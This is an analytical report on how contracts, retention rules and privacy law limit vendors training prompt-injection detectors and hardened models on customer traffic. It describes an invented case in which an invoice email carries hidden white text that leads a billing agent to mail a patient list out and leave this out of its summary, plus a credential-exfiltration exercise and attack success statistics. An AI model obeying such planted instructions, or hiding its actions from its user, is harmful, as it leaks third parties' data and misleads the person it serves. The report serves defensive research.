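# Privacy and data-retention limits on training prompt-injection defenses with customer traffic

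## How injection attempts reach a vendor, and what can be done with them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) classes it as a form of social engineering, close to phishing, in which a third party misleads the model. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any web page it has fetched as one run of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications have no reliable way to mark where instructions end and data begins.

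The danger grew when vendors (the companies that supply models or products built on them) began selling agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a mail search or a browser, reads the result, and chooses the next call. Tool output is anything that a tool, connected app or website returns. A connector lets the agent read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox or file store. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a recent product of this kind, in which always-on agents each have their own computer and work across the apps the customer connects.

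The main threat to agents is indirect prompt injection, where the attacker puts an instruction into an email, web page or file and never touches the customer's account. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source but, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes, cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. When an agent reads it, the text goes to the vendor's model along with the rest of the customer content (prompts, files, tool outputs and responses). Vendors could learn from these attacks, but the attacks are inside mail and files that customers want to keep private, and contracts and privacy law restrict what a vendor may do with that content.

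### Attacks on a customer and misuse by a customer

In a jailbreak, the user is an adversary trying to make the model do something its maker forbids, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually aim at publicly harmful content, while injections hurt particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) call the two "fundamentally different problems" in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, even though some of the attacks and defenses overlap.

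A customer who misuses a model would prefer that the vendor kept no records, while a customer under attack may welcome the vendor's help but still not want strangers reading its mail. Much of the 2026 argument about data retention concerned misuse, and permission to keep data for catching misuse does not automatically include permission to train on attacks.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher phished an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a ready-made prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing anomalous for a classifier to detect, and a log of the session would look much like a log of a customer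 stealing credentials on purpose.

### Two defenses that learn from examples

A vendor can get a good deal of protection against injection without attack data. It can make the agent ask for approval before it sends anything, or run it in a sandbox that blocks connections to unknown addresses. Customer traffic could matter for the two kinds of defense that learn from examples.

An injection detector is a separate, often small model that scores text for signs of injection. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, through proxies that can inspect what a tool returns before the main model reads it. To build a detector, a trainer gathers and labels attack texts and harmless texts, then adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two. The trainer then picks a threshold above which the system blocks the text or raises a warning. The harmless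 examples matter as much as the attacks, because customers will switch off a detector that keeps flagging ordinary invoices.

Adversarial training changes the main model. The trainer runs the model through tasks that contain injections and rewards it for ignoring them. In November 2025, Anthropic described doing this with simulated web content. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn it for resisting and still finishing their original task. Each training scenario needs a task, a set of tools, a place where the attacker could plausibly write, and a test of whether the attack succeeded, so a list of attack strings isn't enough.

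Training on a fixed list of attacks also works badly. Only 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. When Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks aimed at that model, 96% succeeded. They conclude, as researchers earlier did from work on image classifiers, that adversarial training yields real robustness only when the trainer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns.

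Vendors can run both defenses without customer traffic, and at least one describes doing so. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources for Google's catalog of attacks: human red-teaming (staff who attack the product on purpose), automated red-teaming, a bounty program for outside researchers, and public disclosures. The list does not include customers' mailboxes. Google generates synthetic variants of the catalogued attacks and uses them to retrain its detectors and harden its Gemini model.

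### A hospital's invoice email

In an invented case, a clerk in a hospital's billing office asks an agent each morning to read the new invoices, match them to purchase orders and draft the payments. The agent has connectors to the office's invoice mailbox and the shared file store, and it can send mail. One day a message arrives, apparently from a supplier of surgical gloves, with a plausible invoice for $4,180. Under the total, in white text on a white background, the sender has written that the supplier's account needs reconciling before payment, that the assistant should send the current patient balance list to an audit address, and that the summary need not mention this routine step.

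The clerk sees a glove invoice, but the agent also reads the paragraph in white text. It then searches the file store, opens the list, mails it out, drafts the payment and reports that it has processed eleven invoices.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a prompt-injection email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was a chatty note about "restructuring materials" that told the assistant it had full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

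The vendor's record of the glove invoice, if the vendor keeps one, would have three parts, and a trainer would need a fourth.

| Part | In the hospital case | Use to a trainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack text | The white paragraph, about sixty words | The thing to detect or ignore |
| Private material around it | The invoice, the mail thread, the hospital's standing instructions to the agent, the patient list | Shows what normal work looks like and why the attack was plausible |
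| The agent's later actions | The file search, then the outgoing mail with the list attached | Shows that the attack worked |
| Label | Missing | The verdict: attack or harmless |

The attacker wrote the first part, which probably reveals little about the hospital unless it includes a clerk's name or a real account number. The patient list appears twice, once when the agent opens it and again as an attachment.

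Successful injections are hard to label because they can go unnoticed. Anthropic observes that once poisoned tool output has steered an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorized call. The clerk won't complain, because the summary looked normal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which most scenarios required the attack to leave no clue in the agent's final answer. Entrants still succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

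The email itself doesn't settle the matter either. Hospitals do send balance lists to auditors, and the person who knows whether this address belongs to one works at the hospital. OpenAI similarly says that, for filters between an agent and the outside world, detecting a well-made injection amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A vendor could let its existing detector assign the labels, but it would then collect mostly attacks that the detector already catches.

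### Five things a vendor might do with the record

1. Scan it in transit. A detector scores the email on its way to the model and blocks or flags it. Nothing has to outlive the request.
2. Store it. The vendor writes some or all of the record to disk, typically in an abuse-monitoring log, a temporary record that exists to detect misuse. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the vendor stores no content after answering, with stated exceptions.
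3. Let a person read it. An employee or contractor opens the record to investigate it or to label it.
4. Train a detector on it. The text becomes an example for a classifier that puts out a score and writes no prose.
5. Train a general model on it. The text shapes a model that writes for every other customer, and language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

A vendor can do some of these without the others, such as scanning and storing traffic without reading it. In 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated review with encrypted storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. A category or score sent without the content is a safety signal. OpenAI could learn from it that something had happened at the hospital, but it would contain almost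 nothing to train on.

Training usually depends on the earlier steps. To train on the glove invoice in the ordinary way, a vendor has to store a copy for a while, and somebody probably has to read it to label it correctly. So a ban on storage or human reading can prevent training even where no rule mentions training.

The vendor can't resolve most of the conflict with privacy by keeping only the sixty words and deleting the rest, because the attack texts that beat detectors tend to look harmless on their own. Nasr and colleagues print one such text, a note saying that company policy requires the reader to log calendar changes by deleting a certain temporary file. They conclude that detectors can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without many more false alarms. The white paragraph also reads as office procedure on its own. Only its surroundings make it suspicious, since a glove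 supplier has no business with patient balances.

### Are real attempts worth more than invented ones?

Entrants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. The organizers acknowledge that real attackers would rarely know as much. Attacks written for a test environment are also tailored to it, so each of the cases in *Beyond Instruction Override* would need redesigning before it could work against a real deployment.

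The text surrounding an attack is probably the better reason to use real data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on prompts reformatted to resemble tool output or a retrieved passage, and the reformatting mainly increased false alarms on harmless text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which several production detectors failed on indirect attacks and standard tests overstated detector quality. This suggests that the thousands of legitimate invoices in the hospital's mailbox may be its most useful data, including the few that request that a list be sent to an auditor. The vendor has the weakest security reason for keeping those messages because they contain no attack.

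Attackers also adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success near zero. They argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from those in a fixed data set. A vendor watching live traffic would have a chance of seeing a new technique when it first appears.

However, anyone can collect injection attempts from the public web without access to a customer's account. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections there, most of them in a crawl of 1.2 billion addresses, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template is a command to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers. Models complied at most 8% of the time. Google ran a similar sweep in 2026 and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and amateur experiments, though the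 malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These findings are weak evidence about attacks like the glove invoice, because both studies covered public pages, and an attacker who wants a patient list will send the injection directly to the hospital.

Machines can also invent stronger attacks than most people produce. On a copy of the contest scenarios, OpenAI's GPT‑Red found a working attack in 84% of cases, against 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that it was discovering new attack strategies internally before they appeared in the wild. Meanwhile, human attacks are becoming less effective against the best models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a more general test.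 Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks carried over from the human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they used a swarm of cooperating agents to search for new attacks, the strongest versions still succeeded against even the most robust models they tested.

The hardest known attacks therefore come from laboratories, and they may not resemble what criminals send. The swarm's goals were random tool calls unrelated to the user's task, chosen so that a model couldn't pass by recognizing harm. A model that resists them might not resist an injection written as a polite paragraph about reconciling accounts.

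### Value and usability

Is the most valuable attack data also the least usable? A record is valuable if adding it to the training data lowers the success rate of attacks new to the defense by more than adding a manufactured record would, at the same false-alarm rate. A record is more usable when contracts, the law and the customer's own settings let the vendor do more of the five things above, which include training.

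The glove invoice looks valuable because it is a targeted attack that succeeded in a real setting, but hard to use because it is surrounded by health records. Some traffic like it may never reach a vendor, because Anthropic recommends against using its browser agent on pages with regulated data and keeps the agent off by default for organizations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

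Privacy and retention limits might still turn out not to hinder training these defenses. Real attacks might add nothing that GPT‑Red or a swarm of agents doesn't already supply. Or the useful part of an attack might be separable from the private data. For instance, if the hospital discovered the theft, it could send the vendor the white paragraph in a mock invoice.

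## What standard business contracts let vendors keep and train on

What a vendor may do with the glove invoice depends first on the hospital's contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to scan most of what business customers send and can keep much of it for a month. Neither may train on it unless the customer agrees. The exceptions to these rules mostly concern customers who misuse the models, so they don't fit a hospital under attack well.

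Each company spreads its rules over several documents. A services agreement sets out the main promises, and a data processing addendum, which is part of that agreement, governs personal data. Product documentation gives the retention periods for each feature. People who use a chatbot on a personal account accept different terms, which help in interpreting the business ones.

### OpenAI's API

Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data customers send through its API unless they opt in. But by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm.

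The log could therefore hold the whole attack on the hospital for 30 days, including the white paragraph and the patient list. According to a July 2026 capture in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, part of an archive of company terms, OpenAI limits access to stored API data to specialized contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. OpenAI also reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers, partly to learn how customers use its services. It may send samples of the content its models flag to outside companies that help with review.

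Customers can apply for one of two controls that keep their content out of the log, Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR also stops the main chat functions from saving responses for later use, even if the customer's software is set to save them. OpenAI must approve each customer, and approved customers are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Under either control, OpenAI still scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review.

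ZDR also covers less than its name suggests. Some features store data between requests, and OpenAI calls this data "application state". ZDR doesn't cover the state kept by the API's agents function, stored conversations or uploaded files, which remains until the customer deletes it. A hospital with ZDR could therefore build its invoice agent so that the agent's history stays on OpenAI's servers indefinitely. OpenAI still couldn't train on that history, since its documentation rules out training for every function it lists.

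A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first get approval for these abuse-monitoring controls, so the default logs probably underrepresent European and Asian organizations that care where their data is stored. If customers ever allowed OpenAI to build a detector from the logs, the detector might work less well on invoices in German or Japanese.

OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for a particular model. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it notifies the customer in writing and may then keep, and let people read, content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation of its policies or the customer's agreement. It may do this only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Unflagged content stays under the old arrangement. In a variant called Private Retention, OpenAI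 keeps content in encrypted logs that people don't read unless the law requires it.

Safety Retention probably wouldn't cover the glove invoice. The hospital isn't suspected of anything, and a classifier for policy violations is unlikely to flag a billing agent that emails a list of balances.

### Anthropic's API

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company never uses retained data for model training without the customer's express permission.

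Anthropic is less clear about how long it keeps ordinary traffic. The same documentation says it doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its strongest models, where it requires 30-day retention. Yet the settings page offers a 30-day option called "Standard data retention". Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older and undated page, also gives 30 days as the ordinary limit for business customers.

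Under ZDR, Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer, with two large exceptions besides legal duties. If its automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. The older page listed 90 days for business customers, so the period seems to have grown. Anthropic also keeps the results of its user-safety classifiers, even for ZDR customers, to enforce its usage policy. The older page listed a retention period of seven years for these scores.

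Agents often fall outside ZDR at Anthropic, as they do at OpenAI. Anthropic excludes the agents it hosts for customers, and their transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. It also excludes the ordinary Team and Enterprise apps and the feature that connects a model to outside tools from Anthropic's side. When people run Cowork or Claude Code on their own machines, Anthropic's interface for customers' compliance staff can keep transcripts for six years by default, except for sessions under ZDR.

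For some agents, the vendor has a long record that would be useful for training, and getting permission to use it is a bigger obstacle than storing it.

| Arrangement | Scanning | Storage | Staff access | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API, default | Yes | Abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, longer for legal or safety reasons; some features keep data until deletion | Authorized employees and contractors, for set purposes | Only if the customer opts in |
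| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Yes | No content in the log, apart from rare images and files; features may store data | Suspected child-abuse images | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | Yes | As above, and eligible functions store no content as state | Suspected child-abuse images | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | Yes | Flagged content, after written notice | Flagged content | Only if the customer opts in |
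| Anthropic API, standard | Yes | 30 days under the setting named "standard"; flagged sessions up to 2 years | People with a need to know | Only with express permission |
| Anthropic API, ZDR | Yes, and Anthropic keeps the classifier results | No content, except for legal reasons or flagged sessions, up to 2 years | People with a need to know | Only with express permission |

### Claude on other companies' clouds

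Many large customers buy models through a cloud provider, which may hold the records of their traffic instead of the model's developer. For Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages in Google Cloud, Anthropic names the cloud provider as the party that processes the data and refers customers to that provider's retention rules. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide that its technology gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs on those two platforms. Anthropic (2024) said it received usage data from Claude customers on Google's Vertex AI service, such as the volume of requests, but not customer content.

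Anthropic would therefore not ordinarily see a glove invoice that went through Bedrock, even if the hospital were happy to share it. For its strongest models, however, Anthropic may process retained data for safety reviews.

Anthropic is the data processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry (a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud), Claude Platform on AWS, and a second version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. The AWS platform and this second Google version follow Anthropic's own retention policy, with zero data retention (ZDR) on request. Two hospitals using the same Claude model through Google Cloud could therefore have different companies holding their logs, depending on which version they bought.

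### What a score can teach without its text

The effect of zero data retention (ZDR) on attack data depends on who uses it as well as how much traffic it covers. OpenAI says the organizations it works with on Private Safety Processing handle financial records and health data, among other things. If ZDR customers generally handle such sensitive data, their traffic could include many of criminals' carefully targeted attacks, even if it is a small share of the total.

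For these customers, a vendor may be left with only scores. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI describes its classifier results as metadata that doesn't contain the underlying business data. The results Anthropic keeps under ZDR come from misuse classifiers, and its article on the subject doesn't mention injection detectors. But suppose a vendor did keep an injection detector's score for every tool output, along with the time and the account.

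It could learn something about rates. Call the share of tool outputs that contain an attack *a*, the share of attacks the detector catches *d*, and the share of harmless texts it flags by mistake *e*. The share it flags overall is then

f = a × d + (1 − a) × e

and so

a = (f − e) / (d − e).

If the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.10% of harmless texts in laboratory tests, and it flags 0.14% of live tool outputs, the formula gives about 445 attacks per million outputs. But if the true false-alarm rate on real invoices is 0.14%, there were no attacks. Reformatting alone raised false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*, so an error of this size, four harmless texts in every ten thousand, is plausible. The vendor would have to read some of the flagged texts to find it.

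Trends are more trustworthy, as long as the detector and the mix of mail stay the same. If forty unrelated accounts that normally get one alert a week each get ten on the same Tuesday, somebody has probably launched an attack campaign, although a change to a popular invoicing program's template could also be the cause. The vendor could warn the forty customers, or make its agents ask for approval more often until the alerts die down.

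Scores contain no new wording to train on, and attacks that the detector misses get the same low scores as ordinary glove invoices. If the vendor had stored the text, it could respond to a newly published technique by running an improved detector over last month's traffic to find earlier uses. It can't do this with old scores, because they reflect only what the old detector could recognize.

### Does a promise not to train "our models" cover a detector?

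When a vendor promises a customer, such as a hospital, not to train its models on the customer's data, the customer probably takes "models" to mean ones like Claude or GPT. Could the vendor keep that promise and still train a separate injection detector on the hospital's mail?

Whether Anthropic may train a prompt-injection classifier on customer traffic depends partly on which document one reads. The promise in its help page *How do you use personal data in model training?* concerns training "our models", which might mean only the models Anthropic sells. The commercial terms, which are the actual contract, bar Anthropic from training any "models" on customer content and make no exception for safety. A classifier trained on examples is a model in the ordinary technical sense.

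Anthropic's service-specific terms also support this broad reading. Under the clause on fine-tuning, which means adapting a model with extra data, a customer doesn't breach the training ban by having a model customized on its own data, so long as the training is solely for that customer's use. The drafters evidently thought the ban might otherwise cover even a model that only one customer would use.

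The consumer documents are stronger evidence that "models" includes safety classifiers. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said the company wouldn't use consumers' conversations to train "our models", except those flagged for safety review. Anthropic could use the flagged conversations to get better at detecting violations, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". It would hardly have needed that exception if "our models" had never included safety classifiers. The business terms contain no similar exception. Anthropic's older page gives both rules together, saying that business customers' data won't be used for "any model training purposes" without permission and that the safety exception applies to consumers.

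Other consumer terms go further. Under terms excerpted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may train on consumers' material unless they opt out, and even after they opt out it uses flagged material to improve its detection of harmful content. Consumer accounts may therefore give Anthropic a legitimate supply of real text for training safety classifiers. But a conversation has to be flagged first, and the listed purposes again seem closer to catching misuse than to protecting a user's mailbox from prompt injection.

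Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) provides the best argument for letting the company train a detector on business traffic. The addendum, which prevails over the main terms if the two conflict, lists "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services" as a permitted kind of processing. A vendor could argue that a detector has to learn from recent attacks to maintain security.

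This argument seems weak because the two documents don't obviously conflict. A company can have permission to process data for security and still be barred from training on it. The addendum also requires Anthropic to follow the customer's documented instructions, including those in the main agreement, which contains the training ban. The security wording better supports testing, where Anthropic would measure an existing detector's error rate on live traffic without changing the detector.

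OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement lets it use customer content as necessary to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and "prevent abuse". The next sentence forbids using that content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. This restriction refers to "the Services" rather than to "models". ConductAtlas quotes both sentences in its record of the agreement.

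Training an injection detector seems to fall under both sentences, because it helps prevent abuse (if planting an injection counts as abuse) and improves the service. OpenAI could argue that a purely internal tool that helps its staff find customers who break the rules is for enforcement and isn't part of what the customer buys. That argument would be harder to make for an injection detector, which runs inside the product and makes it better. The contract may therefore leave OpenAI more room to train systems that catch rule-breaking customers than systems that protect customers from injections.

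Among OpenAI's older documents, the *Business terms* (2023) treated classifiers as a kind of AI model, which supports counting a detector as one. They also lacked the words "prevent abuse". But the *Data processing addendum* (2024) let OpenAI use information derived from customers' personal data to improve its systems, once the information was de-identified, anonymized or aggregated so that it no longer counted as personal and didn't identify the customer. The addendum also overrode the main agreement where the two conflicted. OpenAI might therefore have argued that it could learn from the white paragraph once it had removed every trace of the hospital.

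OpenAI's (2025) addendum, which took effect on January 1, 2026, no longer includes that permission. It lets OpenAI process personal data only to deliver the services and only on the customer's instructions. Those instructions include the main agreement, so OpenAI still has permission to prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add nothing about training on business content or about detectors.

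Both companies' business terms probably forbid training a shared injection detector on customer content without permission. Anthropic's terms are clearer on this, though neither passage mentions detectors by name. A public ruling is unlikely because both companies send disputes to arbitration.

A vendor can also learn from an attack without training on it. Suppose an Anthropic employee investigating a flagged session reads the white paragraph, then writes twenty new injections in the same style for next month's training run. Anthropic hasn't literally trained on the hospital's content. But its commercial terms treat that content as confidential and let Anthropic use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and it isn't obvious that writing training data counts as either. OpenAI's terms, which ban using content to "develop or improve" its services, cover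 this case more plainly.

These limits are also contractual, so they can change. Anthropic can amend its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, although not retroactively. It could add a safety exception for future traffic, like the one for consumers, if it were willing to discuss it with its customers.

### What customers can hand over

Both companies let customers opt in to training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* directs customers who want to help improve its models to a setting in the API dashboard. Through Anthropic's Development Partner Program, customers can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic use what they submit for its own products and services, including to train models. On its older page, Anthropic said that it de-identified API data from customers who had opted in before training on it, and that it kept data for ten years if users had opted in or sent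 feedback.

Anthropic gives Claude Code sessions as its example of data from the program, and a software firm with routine code risks less by joining than a hospital with patient records. A detector that learns from volunteers' traffic would probably be trained on more instructions hidden in code repositories than in supplier invoices.

Vendors can also get training data from customer feedback. OpenAI may use feedback from business customers without restriction, and Anthropic may train on material that users explicitly report, for example with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Feedback identifies only the attacks that somebody notices, and the hospital's clerk might well have missed the attack and clicked thumbs up. The thumbs-down reports would mix clumsy injections with complaints about formatting. A report may also share more than the user intends, if it includes a patient list that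 the agent opened during the task.

A customer that discovers an attack can send it to the vendor, though the contracts don't clearly require this. Customers of either company must report when their accounts are compromised or accessed without authorization, but the glove-invoice attacker never entered the hospital's account. The agent used its own permissions. If the hospital opens a support case, OpenAI processes only the customer data the hospital chooses to share. Sharing an email so that an engineer can diagnose a problem isn't the explicit agreement that OpenAI's contract requires before it can use the content to improve its services. A hospital that wants other customers to benefit should give OpenAI written permission to train on the sample.

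Anthropic's fine-tuning clause suggests a smaller arrangement, in which a vendor trains a detector on one hospital's mail for that hospital alone. Because the training data would include the hospital's own invoices, the detector should raise fewer false alarms. But it would learn only from attacks on that hospital, which may be few, and somebody there would still have to label them.

Finally, the vendor may get the same attack from somewhere else. Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality clauses both exclude information that becomes public through no fault of the vendor, or that the vendor properly receives from a third party. If a security company publishes the white paragraph, or the attacker also sends it to a bait mailbox the vendor set up, these contracts don't stop the vendor from training on that copy. An email sent to thousands of offices will eventually reach someone who can share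 it, but there may be no other copy of an email written for one hospital.

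## Emails, files and web pages that agents read

In October 2025, Anthropic told consumers who allow training that it may use their whole conversations and "data collected when using Claude for Chrome", its browser agent, but not "raw content from connectors", such as emails from a linked mailbox. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* had the same wording in August 2026. The exclusion also covers servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Connector material can become training data if someone copies it directly into the conversation.

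This rule matters a lot for injection defenses, because indirect injections arrive in tool outputs. If the billing clerk had handled the glove invoice from a personal Claude account, with the mailbox connected and training switched on, Anthropic could have trained on the clerk's request and on Claude's report of eleven processed invoices. It couldn't have trained on the email or the patient list, which came through connectors. Without them, the transcript looks like a routine success. (Anthropic doesn't spell out whether a passage that Claude quotes from an email counts as copied.)

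Feedback has the same gap. When a user clicks thumbs down, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years, but without the raw connector content. A second page, *Is my data used for model training?*, states the same rule for Anthropic's business products. A complaint about the invoice session would therefore probably not include the patient list, but it would also omit the white paragraph that caused the problem.

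The exclusion probably also covers the flagged consumer conversations that Anthropic may use to train safety classifiers, because Anthropic words it as a limit on all chat data used for "improving our models". That wording could be read more narrowly.

The email can still end up on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic logs the parameters and responses of connector calls, so it may have a record of the attack that it can't train on.

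### The same email in a browser

The clerk could instead have opened the mailbox as a web page and asked Claude for Chrome to read it there. The data Anthropic may train on includes browser data, so the same white paragraph could become a training example, and so could the patient list if the agent opened it in another tab. The email is equally private in both cases, and the only difference is how the agent fetched it.

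Data from browser agents could be valuable for injection defenses because it can include content a crawler could miss, such as pages behind a login or injections that a malicious site might show only to visitors that look like AI agents. The data may also include what the agent did next.

But these examples come from a narrow group of people. Anthropic excludes business customers' sessions by default, excludes the sessions of consumers who decline training, and advises against using the browser agent on pages with regulated data. A detector would therefore probably be trained on many shopping sites and personal inboxes but few pages from hospital billing offices.

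### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI and Google also apply different rules to the same material depending on how it is accessed. The table assumes a personal account whose owner has switched training on.

| How the agent gets the material | May the vendor train on it? |
| --- | --- |
| Claude, through a connector | No, unless someone copies it into the chat |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes |
| ChatGPT, through a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account | Only if the user pastes or uploads it, ChatGPT includes it in a response, or someone submits the conversation as feedback |
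| ChatGPT, through other connected apps | Sometimes; OpenAI excludes some sources and tool responses |
| Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps | No |
| The separate Gemini app, when the user shares Workspace data with it | Yes, under that app's own terms |

In December 2025, OpenAI told people on its personal plans that it might train on information from apps if they left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. The newer *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* is more cautious, applying the setting to "eligible conversation content" and warning that some apps and sources have further restrictions.

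OpenAI doesn't train its "generalized models" on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or on anything derived from it, even when the user's model-improvement setting is on. The exceptions are feedback, material the user pastes or uploads, and whatever appears in ChatGPT's response. With the setting off, OpenAI doesn't use app data to improve its models even if the data appears in the conversation.

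The exception for responses would give OpenAI a skewed sample of attacks. The white paragraph included an instruction not to mention the reconciliation step, so if the attack works, the response won't show it. If ChatGPT spots the attack and quotes it in a warning, OpenAI can train on the quotation. OpenAI would therefore tend to collect injections that its model had already caught or that were meant to show the user something, such as a false payment address in a summary.

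User feedback is a better source of training data at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because a user who submits a conversation to OpenAI as feedback can make the Google data in it available for training. However, users still report only the attacks they notice.

OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, widen the difference between connectors and browsers. Each dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Since December 2, 2026, a dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved logins if the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Xcelcor advises users to check whether OpenAI trains its models on a dot's work. A dot could read Gmail through the connected app, where the special Google limits apply, or possibly by signing in to the Gmail website. OpenAI says those limits cover "connected Google apps", so they may not protect mail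 that a dot reads on the website.

Agents like these also read more for each word the user types. A dot can keep working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. ChatGPT users can also set up a task that runs when a new message arrives in Gmail, with conditions on the sender or subject. An attacker who guesses the conditions can start the agent by sending an email, and so has some control over when the agent reads the injection, even on a day when the user types nothing.

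Google treats user data differently when Gemini is a feature of Gmail or Docs than when it is a separate assistant. Google promises subscribers to its AI plans in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that the built-in feature doesn't train on their content, and doesn't store prompts or outputs without permission. But people with personal accounts who share Workspace data with the separate Gemini app, or let it see their screen, may be supplying training data. They can control whether Google uses their future activity in the app to improve its AI, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*.

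Google also has spam reports, which the other two vendors lack, and may use them in anonymized or aggregated form to improve spam protection. If enough people report the glove email, Gmail might block similar messages before any agent reads them, without anyone training an injection detector. However, an email written for one hospital may never attract enough reports.

### Other people's words

Users choose what to type into a chatbot, but they don't write most of what an agent reads. The glove invoice contains the supplier's words and probably its bank details. Colleagues wrote the earlier messages in the thread, and the balance list describes patients. Most of these people have no agreement with the vendor and will never learn that an agent read about them.

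In its policy for people who don't use its products, Anthropic acknowledges that their personal data can enter training through what users submit. Depending on where they live, these people may be able to request a copy of the data, object, or ask Anthropic to delete it, though Anthropic warns that such requests are complex to carry out for training data. Before making one, a patient would have to find out that a clerk had connected a mailbox containing their data to Claude.

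The usual safeguards also protect users better than they protect these bystanders. Before training on a consumer's chats, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address. This hides the clerk's identity, but the names in the balance list still identify the patients. The patients' privacy depends on Anthropic's separate promise to filter or obfuscate sensitive data and, in Europe, also on whether the vendor has a lawful basis for using their data.

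### Rules set by Gmail and Slack

The services that agents read from have their own rules for software that uses their APIs, the interfaces they offer to outside programs. A vendor may need permission from the service as well as from its customer.

Under Google's Limited Use rules for Workspace data, developers may use what they obtain from Gmail, Drive and similar services only to provide or improve features that are prominent in their own app. Google forbids them to use it "to create, train, or improve" an AI model "beyond that specific user's personalized model". Google lets developers transfer data for security purposes, such as investigating abuse, and let people read it when security requires, but lists no security exception for training.

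The same policy requires developers to protect their apps against prompt injection, using Google Cloud's Model Armor or another safeguard. A developer must therefore defend its users' mail against injections but can't train a shared detector on that mail.

Google allows developers to use mail to improve an email assistant, but its training ban appears to cover a shared detector even if the detector makes the assistant better. A developer could argue that the ban covers only "other" uses, but that reading would exempt almost all training, because developers nearly always train models to improve their products. It would also make the exception for a user's personalized model pointless. Even tuning a shared detector's threshold on real mail looks risky, since Google's ban includes improving a model.

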